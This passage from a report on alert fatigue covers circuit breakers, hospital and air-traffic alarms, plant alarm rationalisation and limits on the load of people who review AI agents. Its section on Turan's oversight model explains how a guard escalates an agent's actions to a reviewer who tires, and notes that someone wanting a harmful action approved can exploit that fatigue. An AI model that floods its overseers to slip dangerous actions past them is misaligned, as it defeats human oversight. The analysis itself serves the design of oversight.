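Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. Even the lowest tier blocks trading, and the top tier blocks it for longer. The exchanges don't have to know whether the selling is a mistake. A fifteen-minute halt gives traders time to reassess prices and find buyers, and it does much less harm than a needless closure for the day.

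The index reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It did so within six minutes of the opening on March 9, 12 and 16, taking only one second on March 16, and just before 1 p.m. on March 18. The index never reached the second threshold, though it fell by as much as 12.2% on March 16.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market. All the stocks in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon became steadier. The main flaw was in futures, which the Chicago exchange CME halted by hand about a minute late. The working group consisted of the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so it was largely assessing its members' own system. It also couldn't observe what would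 have happened without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to estimate this. It found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading and encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen most.

People who expect a block may change what they do before it happens. Traders who expect a halt may sell quickly to avoid being stuck with their shares, and so trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which price swings and trading both increase sharply near the threshold, along with data that support it. But research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020.

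The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argues partly that the index kept falling after the halts, so it was not being drawn to 7% in particular. This is weak evidence, because a later fall doesn't show whether traders rushed to sell before the halt. March 11 is more persuasive, since the index fell by 6.1% and then recovered without reaching the threshold. However, only the March 18 halt followed a gradual decline. The other three came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush, at least during regular trading.

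The effect may be stronger when the next halt is close and long. In October 1997, the US circuit breakers halted trading for half an hour after the market fell about 4.5%. The market kept falling when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed it for the day at about 7%. The industry later thought that the closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of an early closure might have added to the selling. Similarly, in January 2016, China's circuit breakers lasted four days before the authorities suspended them, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, and critics blamed them for panic selling. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that they failed to stabilise the market. The 20% threshold in the US would also end the day's trading, but under the current rules the index has not come close enough to it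 to test whether traders would rush to sell.

The same could happen on a small scale with the purchasing agent. If employees know it stops at $50,000 a day, they may submit their requests early, including some that could have waited until next week. The company could reduce this by letting a manager approve urgent orders after the block.

### When a block is worth its cost

The cost comparison used earlier for setting thresholds can also help with the choice between a soft stop and a hard stop. As before, p is the probability of danger, r the share of dangers that the person catches when asked, and M the cost of a miss. D is the extra cost of blocking a safe action instead of asking about it. If the block stops every dangerous action, it is the cheaper choice when

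p(1 − r)M > (1 − p)D

The left side is the harm that gets past a soft stop, and the right side is the harm that the block does to safe actions. With M at 50, some invented values give these results:

| Dangers caught by a soft stop | Extra cost of blocking a safe action | Block when the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 90% | 5 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 4% |
| 50% | 50 | 67% |

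A block is thus most useful when people often override soft stops when they shouldn't. The last row resembles urgent medical care, where blocking the right treatment can be as bad as allowing the wrong one.

A block requires certainty that the action is wrong. Citigroup's system did not need information about the trader's purpose to refuse a $444 billion order, but the hospital's system would have needed information about the patient's condition. The system can block the purchasing agent's payments above the daily limit because the company set that limit, but a payment that only looks unusual should prompt a question. The automatic checks on some AI agents likewise never approve certain actions and leave others to a person's judgement.

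There is less reason to block an action that is easy to undo, because a miss does little harm. Some actions are only partly reversible: Citigroup could buy back the shares it had sold, but not at the price it sold them for. In such cases, the company can block only the irreversible part. For example, the agent could place the order but hold the $20,000 deposit.

The harm from a delay depends on how long the block lasts as well as on what it stops, so a brief halt can be reasonable on much weaker evidence than a refusal. An investor can tolerate a fifteen-minute interruption, but a three-day delay can be dangerous for a patient who needs an anticoagulant. If waiting may cause serious harm, the block needs a fast way to make exceptions, or the system should use a soft stop.

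A phone number on the screen does not guarantee a way past the block. The Pennsylvania alert told some clinicians to call the pharmacy, and treatment was still late. The person who takes the call must be available, have the authority to lift the block and know enough to judge the case. If the purchasing agent blocks an order at six in the evening and only the finance director can release it, the company needs a deputy for the evenings she is away. Exceptions must also remain rare. If the deputy approves every request without looking, the block becomes a soft stop that users can override with a phone call. TechTarget's summary of the review by Powers and colleagues mentions a study that attributed users' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they occurred.

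Blocks need regular checks because their mistakes are easy to overlook. A block that wrongly stops an order may leave only a missed treatment, not the kind of accident that a failed warning may leave to investigate. The Pennsylvania researchers found the four delays because they looked for them every month. Limits can also become too loose without anyone noticing. In March 2020, during turbulent markets, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. It did not review the change until after the error two years later, and then took four days to restore the 5% limit.

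## How does alert fatigue undermine the tiers?

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive many alerts, most of them needing no action, and become less attentive and responsive to them. It undermines tiers because people start to treat urgent alerts like the needless ones they routinely dismiss. The best-supported cause is a high share of alerts that give people no useful information. There is less evidence that repetition or a heavy workload is enough to cause it. Air traffic controllers seem to have kept responding to real conflicts despite many false alerts.

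Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, define alarm fatigue as slower or less frequent responses caused by exposure to too many alarms. That cause is hard to establish, and a low response rate alone does not show fatigue. A doctor may override a drug alert, for example, because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and have not established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

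### False alarms in the top tiers

Patient monitors in intensive care raise an alarm when a reading leaves its set range or the heart rhythm changes. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per day at each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

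A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, points out that alarms from different patients can coincide, so nurses have to choose which to answer first. Tiers are supposed to help with this choice. The San Francisco monitors had four tiers: a crisis alarm beeped three times and kept repeating, a warning beeped twice, an advisory beeped once, and a message was silent.

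Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms, covering six kinds of dangerous heart rhythm, against each patient's other signals and found that 88.8% were false. The hospital's default settings classed three of the six kinds as crisis alarms and three as warnings, so these false alarms came from the top two tiers. Even brushing one's teeth could set off a crisis alarm, which sounded until someone silenced it.

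Even the true alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat, leaving about 12 that needed treatment.

Nurses who hear alarms like these every day have good reason to expect the next one to be false, because only about 11% of the checked alarms were true. That is far below the level of about 40% at which many people in the Berlin experiments began to ignore nearly all alerts. However, a nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient, while most of those participants had no way to check the container. Drew and colleagues counted alarms and judged their accuracy, so their figures don't show how often nurses ignored them.

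Their paper also describes a death in 2010 at a prestigious American hospital. The monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and staff may have heard the alarms, dismissed them and forgotten.

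Ignoring the lowest tier can eventually disable the highest. When the heart signal is noisy, the monitor first shows a silent "Artifact" message. If the noise continues, the monitor suspends all detection of abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. It then sounds a continuous foghorn tone, but the patient has no crisis alarms for heart rhythm until someone fixes the signal.

### Repeated reminders and busy clinicians

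People may respond less to alerts because they have learned that most are uninformative, or because repetition dulls their attention even to useful ones. If uninformative alerts are the problem, people should respond less when they get more of them, whereas if repetition is the problem, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less as it recurs.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

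Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which were reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. If clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time.

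If more reminders caused the lower acceptance, a new reminder could do more harm than good. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. Whoever added the fourth reminder would probably consider it a success, because some clinicians would accept it and nobody would connect it with the drop in acceptance of the other three.

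But the study was observational. An ignored reminder may well come back at the next visit, so some clinicians may have had many repeats because they ignored reminders. The researchers also couldn't tell which overrides were mistakes.

A randomised trial of public health messages, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence that volume matters. The odds that people remembered a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. But the trial tested memory, and a clinician can act on an alert and then forget it. However, an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, and a later study also found none.

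The evidence for dulled attention is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance fell after an early peak only for the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But the clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been tired of reminders before the new ones appeared.

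In an earlier randomised study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have become less attentive to the alerts, or they may have learned that few of their patients were suitable.

Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance of alerts and the number of patients or visits per year, although busier people might be expected to accept fewer because they have less time to read. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses in early 2024 and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. Both measures of workload are crude. A doctor with twice as many visits may work twice as many days, and neither measure captures short periods when many demands arrive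 at once.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study published in 2026, hospital staff blamed time pressure, information overload and bad timing for the problem. One participant said that an alert about a patient's resuscitation status appeared when they opened the record to do something else. The alert may have been correct and important, but it interrupted like a warning when an advisory would have been enough. Staff who get used to closing such alerts immediately may close a real warning in the same way.

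### When most alarms are high priority

Designers can weaken the top tier by putting too many alerts in it. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The same caution probably leads them to put alerts in higher tiers. If someone is hurt because a designer ranked an alert too low, the mistake is easy to trace. Ranking an alert too high makes every other high-tier alert slightly less credible, and nobody can trace an accident to that loss of credibility.

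With its first set of thresholds, the purchasing agent issued 12 warnings a year, of which 9 (75%) were true. Suppose that after one bad day the company turns every caution into a warning. The manager now gets warnings on 33 days a year, and only the same 9 (27%) are true. She hears about trouble earlier, but she no longer has a signal reserved for problems that require her to drop everything.

In San Francisco, the hospital had changed the manufacturer's tiers for the 16 kinds of heart rhythm alarm:

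| Tier | Manufacturer's default | Hospital's default |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 5 | 3 |
| Warning | 0 | 3 |
| Advisory | 0 | 4 |
| Message (silent) | 11 | 6 |

The hospital made the crisis tier more selective, but it also added sound to five kinds of alarm that the manufacturer had left silent, doubling the number of rhythms that could set off an audible alarm. Each addition may have seemed reasonable, since each rhythm can matter for some patients. But one of them was atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days, and Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the main causes of excessive alarms.

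The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows how an overfull top tier affects operators in an emergency. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds, and that 87% of the alarms on the system were high priority.

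If each alarm took ten seconds to read and understand, two operators working without a break could have handled about 130 of the 275 alarms. Sorting by priority would barely have helped. If 87% of the 275 were also high priority, an operator who looked only at those would still have had about 240 to read.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings and says that it made the operators' response less effective. The control panel also had no display giving an overview of the process, and inadequate maintenance had contributed to the valve problem, so it is impossible to say whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. The operators faced 275 alarms in eleven minutes, which even someone on their first day, with complete trust in the system, could not have read. Their difficulty therefore differed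 from that of a nurse who has lost trust in alarms after years of hearing false ones.

Even a smaller number of minor alerts can lead people to dismiss a serious one. In a chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite, experts looked for cases in which clinicians had wrongly overridden an alert about a drug interaction with warfarin. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of less critical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This is unusually direct evidence that lower-tier alerts can interfere with higher-tier ones, although it comes from one small study.

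Alerts that look or sound alike make the problem worse, because people can't tell which tier they are dismissing. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) suggests that if air traffic controllers hear frequent false conflict alarms that sound the same as the alarms for low altitude or restricted airspace, they might come to disregard all three. The paper gives no data on how often this happens. Citigroup's 711 alerts posed a related problem, since they all appeared as lines in one list.

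### Switching the alerts off

Some people respond to needless alerts by disabling them. An explosion destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010. For a year before that, the rig had operated with its combustible gas alarm inhibited so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night. Ruskin and colleagues count this among the causes of the disaster.

Hospital staff have also ignored alarms from wearable monitors, which track patients' vital signs outside intensive care. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of the effects of these alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. These counts don't show how large the harm was, because they give a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. Some of the alarms that staff ignored could have indicated that a patient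 was getting worse. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not keep up with them.

A tired nurse may still respond to the next alarm, but nobody can respond to one that is switched off, including colleagues on the next shift, who may not know it is off. On any given night, switching off an alarm spares the crew an expected disturbance but leaves them without warning of a danger that will almost certainly not occur. The same reasoning applies the next night, so the alarm can stay off for a year.

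### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 such alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true ones, seemed to be absent.

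An FAA team had found something similar two years earlier. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 62% of those from en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% of those from terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow, although similar figures in a hospital's records might be mistaken for severe fatigue. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

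The team estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were unnecessary. A later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), put the figures at 62% for en-route centres and 44% for terminal facilities, the same as the shares of alerts that got no response. Adding the alerts that came after the controller had already acted gives almost exactly the 81–87% range. Whether an alert counts as unnecessary therefore depends partly on whether confirming what the person already knows counts as useful.

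Controllers may have done better than the hospital evidence would suggest mainly because they watch the traffic themselves. They often see a conflict developing before the computer raises an alert, so the alert is a second check on their judgement. A nurse may be in another room when the monitor sounds and have only the alarm to go on.

The controllers' alerts were also more credible. About half were true, compared with one in nine of the heart rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. Even a false conflict alert usually concerns two aircraft worth checking, whereas a false alarm caused by tooth brushing has nothing to do with the patient's heart. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the good results to the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement. They also cite a suggestion by Wickens and colleagues that false alerts might sometimes improve controllers' awareness of the traffic.

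This is good evidence that false alerts don't always make people ignore true ones, but five facilities are few for a comparison, and it would not have revealed a problem if controllers at all five had learned to discount alerts equally. More importantly, a controller who acts before the alert doesn't show how they would respond to an alert about a conflict they hadn't noticed, which is the case the alert is for. The FAA had commissioned the 2007 study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, and the study still warned that so many needless alerts could desensitise controllers.

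Some of the hospital staff in the 2026 interview study had also escaped fatigue, but this was because their alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them. As a result, they got no benefit from the tiers.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is often in a position closer to the nurse's than to the controller's, because they have not followed every step that led to the request. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how such a reviewer might tire. In the model, an automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the probability of catching a dangerous action, and depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ, and on the reviewer's capacity, C:

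r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 35th and 50% at the 50th, until it levels off at 20% at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and chose many of them to be difficult. Some were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, some were disguised harmful commands, and some looked alarming but were harmless. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups, 83 actions together, counted as dangerous.

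| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard escalates too much, the reviewer uses up attention on harmless actions and has less left for the dangerous ones that come later. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions through than escalating 64% does. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved can exploit this fatigue. Escalating too little also lets dangerous actions through, because the guard approves them itself.

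Ignoring fatigue leads to very different advice. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. The formula used earlier for setting thresholds also ignores fatigue.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to the behaviour of real reviewers. If the guard escalates all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, the curve implies that the reviewer misses none of the dangers in the first 25 reviews, about 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60. The average is about 52%, close to the 57% in the table, so much of that result follows from the assumed curve. Turan acknowledges that the model's main finding, that more oversight can be less safe, follows directly from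 assuming that reviewers tire in this way.

Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model overstates their accuracy in the first 25 reviews. But they can also recover by taking a break, which the formula does not account for. The percentages are not estimates of what would get through in practice, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while most of what a working agent does is presumably harmless.

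The model also has only one tier of escalation, and the reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive. If the reviewer saw the riskiest requests first, they would judge those while fresh, and the mistakes they made when tired would do less damage. This would work only as far as the risk scores were accurate, and Turan's guard was weak on these difficult actions. To let no dangerous action through without review, it had to escalate practically all the safe ones too.

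### Disagreement about what is risky

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions were risky. Three language models labelled the 125 actions, one playing a cautious reviewer, one a pragmatic reviewer and one a reviewer strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure of agreement between pairs), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The reviewers' majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions.

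The figure of 0.52 can't be used to estimate how much real colleagues would agree. Some of the disagreement was built in because the three parts were designed to differ. People who work together might agree more because they share rules and experience, or less because each knows different things about the project.

Even so, the disagreement matters for alert fatigue, because people differ on what counts as a false alarm. The pragmatic reviewer judged at least 42 of the 125 actions safe that the cautious reviewer did not. If a cautious person set the thresholds and a pragmatic one answered the alerts, at least 42 of the alerts would seem needless to the pragmatic person, who could then learn to dismiss them even though the system was working as its designer intended.

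## What reduces alert fatigue without losing the alerts that matter?

The soundest way to reduce alert fatigue is to remove alerts that call for no action, after working out what would happen if nobody saw each one. It also helps to hold alerts back when they would distract, and to limit how many one person has to judge. It is hard to show that no important alerts have been lost, because a hospital can count its alarms every week, but a death that a deleted alarm would have prevented may happen only once in several years, or never.

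### Going through a plant's alarms one by one

Process plants have the most methodical approach, called alarm rationalisation. Three documents guide it: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. EEMUA first published its guide in 1999 and released a fourth edition in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

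The method depends on a narrow definition of an alarm. In *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*, the International Society of Automation, which publishes the American standard, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal that requires no response may be useful, but it isn't an alarm.

A team from operations, maintenance, process control and safety reviews each alarm. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* gives three screening questions: whether the condition is abnormal, whether the operator has to do something, and whether another alarm already covers it. For each alarm that passes, the team writes down the cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the operator's action and the time available. Only then does it assign a priority and set the threshold, in the order that the equipment maker Rockwell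 Automation recommends. For an invented storage tank, the record might look like this:

| Alarm | Cause | If nobody acts | Operator's action | Time available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level high | Outlet valve stuck | Tank overflows | Stop the feed pump (2 min) | 15 min | Keep, high priority |
| Level rising fast | Outlet valve stuck | Tank overflows | Stop the feed pump (2 min) | 15 min | Merge with "Level high" |
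| Filter pressure rising | Filter clogging | Output falls tomorrow | Call maintenance | 12 hours | Keep, low priority |
| Pump A stopped | Routine switch to pump B | Nothing | None | – | Delete, but keep in the log |
| Tank pressure very high | Vent blocked | Tank ruptures | Open a bypass by hand (10 min) | 2 min | Replace with an automatic relief valve |

The pressure alarm warns of the worst danger in the table, but it leaves the operator two minutes for a response that takes ten. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets out the principle that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. Deleting such an alarm is safe only once something else prevents the rupture.

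Deleting a message needs care even when it requires no action. An operator who later wonders why the flow has changed, for example, may want to know that pump A stopped. Stanton warns in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction has been less successful than people expected, partly because it can deprive operators of information. Moving the message to a log keeps the information without interrupting the operator, which is essentially what an advisory does.

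Because reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests that existing plants start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. But if many alarms have the wrong priority, it recommends a full review, because changing them one at a time can make the ranking less consistent. It also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms to see how many would have remained under the proposed changes. More importantly, the same replay could show which alarms would have disappeared before a real incident.

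### How many alarms can an operator handle?

The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, lists these targets for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
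| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

The average target comes to about six alarms an hour, or 72 in a twelve-hour shift, of which three or four would be high priority. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it falls below five. At Milford Haven, each of the two operators received about 125 alarms every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients in the San Francisco study would have heard about fifteen alarms an hour.

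Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* warns that average alarm rates can mislead. A total of 144 alarms a day meets the target exactly if one comes every ten minutes, but all 144 could also come in a single hour. The guidance therefore has a separate target for peaks.

The average target is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. The estimate is plausible, but it can't justify the peak target, which leaves one minute per alarm. After people questioned the peak target, Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) modelled the limits of human performance in two ways. According to *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005), both analyses suggested that ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset was a reasonable limit.

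A consortium of plant operators and automation vendors later paid Louisiana State University to test whether the accepted figures were right (Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*). In the first study, more than 30 trained students ran a simulated pipeline, and the researchers measured how quickly they acknowledged each alarm and began to correct the problem, and how accurately they corrected it (Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*). Performance dropped severely when the rate rose from ten to twenty alarms in ten minutes (Uhack, 2010, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*).

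Twenty-five working pipeline and refinery operators coped with more. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) found a significant difference in their response times between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes. Ten alarms in ten minutes may be about right for novices and cautious for professionals, at least in a simulator. A real upset can require an operator to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes that rate as manageable only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

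The two studies also compared ways of displaying the tiers. Students responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by priority. Working operators also responded faster on average with grouping, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither study tested the 80/15/5 split. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the split by arguing that too many high-priority alarms mean either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that someone has assigned the wrong priorities. The split is therefore a useful check on the ranking, though 10% in the top tier could be right for an unusually hazardous plant.

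In Stanton's experiment, how well people detected target alarms depended on the rate of alarms but not on the share that were targets. This supports limiting the number of alarms, but seems to conflict with the evidence that low predictive value makes people ignore them. One possible explanation is that participants look for targets because the experimenter has told them to, while a nurse learns over months that looking is usually a waste of time.

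A plant can also meet its targets by hiding alarms. The standards let an operator "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a set time. If the crew of Deepwater Horizon had shelved their gas alarm this way, someone would have had to decide whether to silence it again each time it returned. The IChemE Safety Centre includes shelved alarms among its measures so that a control room can't get good figures just by silencing many alarms.

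### Holding alerts back at the wrong moment

An alert can be true, important and still badly timed. A crew accelerating down a runway may have only a few seconds to choose between stopping and taking off, and the failure of one fuel pump among several can wait until they are in the air. The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to inhibit alerts, which means preventing them from appearing, in three situations:

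- when the crew could cause a hazard by responding to the alert or being distracted by it;
- when the alert gives information the crew doesn't need;
- when one failure sets off several alerts that a single higher-level alert could replace.

An alerting system can inhibit alerts automatically, for example during takeoff and landing. A pilot can also inhibit an alert by hand when the system doesn't recognise the situation, such as a landing with an unusual flap setting that would trigger a configuration alert. The FAA wants a clear indication on the flight deck for as long as a manual inhibit lasts. It also asks manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not reduce safety.

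The crew must be able to silence a false alert that interferes with flying, but the control should not be so handy that they use it by accident or habit. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence an alert. A pilot who clears a message while the fault persists should be able to recall it. These are design requirements and advice based on experience, and the FAA's guidance includes no measurements of how much they reduce distraction.

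Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) point out in *Signal Design Handbook* that air traffic controllers can't tell the ground system that they have already dealt with a hazard. If they could, the system could withhold the alert and keep monitoring in the background. This could prevent many needless alerts. An earlier study estimated that 91% of low-altitude alerts at en-route centres and 61% at terminal facilities needed no intervention. But pilots don't always follow a controller's instruction, so the system would still have to alert the controller if the aircraft kept descending.

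### Fewer alarms on a heart unit

Boston Medical Center reduced the number of alarms on one of its heart-monitoring units by changing the alarm tiers. Many of the unit's "warning" alarms for a fast or slow heart rate stopped on their own when the rate returned to normal, so nurses could safely assume that most would go away. The hospital relaxed the heart-rate limits and moved these alarms into the crisis tier, which required a nurse to respond each time. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms on the pilot unit fell 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week.

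Moving alarms into the top tier can ruin that tier, but it worked in Boston because the new limits removed so many alarms at the same time and each remaining alarm now required a response. Like the strict single alarm in the plant experiments, the change left people less to decide.

The hospital reported no harm from missed heart problems. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison on one unit. Even if none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for a change meant to make patients safer. A larger programme would need to review cardiac arrests and other emergencies to check whether the old settings would have sounded an alarm earlier.

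### Warnings that change their appearance

Deleting alerts doesn't stop attention from fading when a warning is repeated. Anderson, Vance and colleagues have tested whether a security warning keeps people's attention longer if it looks different each time, for example with a new layout, colour or movement. In their 2018 study, participants viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as a warning recurred and only partly recovered overnight.

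They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Among people who always saw the same warning design, the rate of heeding warnings about risky permissions dropped substantially. Among those who saw varied designs, it dropped much less and was still high at the end. This is better evidence than a brain scan alone because the experiment measured what people did with their phones over time.

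Three weeks is short compared with years in a control room, and people may eventually get used to variety too. The method also suits only alerts that deserve attention. Making a needless alert more striking would take more of people's time and teach them that even unusual-looking alerts are needless. In a tiered system, variation could obscure the cues that identify each tier. A designer could vary the layout or movement within a tier while keeping its colour and sound the same, but the experiments did not test this.

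### Load limits for people who review AI agents

A company can add ten more AI agents in an afternoon, and its reviewers then get more approval requests. Plant operators rarely have this problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

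Suppose a manager needs five minutes to judge a caution and fifteen to judge a warning. Six cautions and two warnings then fill an hour. If her company's agents send eighteen cautions an hour and she tries to answer them all, she has three minutes and twenty seconds for each. If she keeps to five minutes, six are left over every hour, and after four hours she has two hours of work waiting. The load limit shows the company this shortage of time while it can still act. Without one, she is likely to keep up by reading less.

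Slowing the agents works only for actions that can wait. A warning that needs an answer in ten minutes shouldn't be put in a two-hour queue, so the company has to keep some of the manager's time free for warnings even when cautions pile up. Reid and colleagues also suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions.

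*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also suggests breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, including periods of working without AI so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge its output. Turan's fatigue model gives a rough estimate of what rotation could achieve. If each reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews, one person who does 50 in a row would miss about 13% of the dangerous actions, assuming these are spread evenly. Two people who do 25 each would miss none in the model, though real reviewers would miss some.

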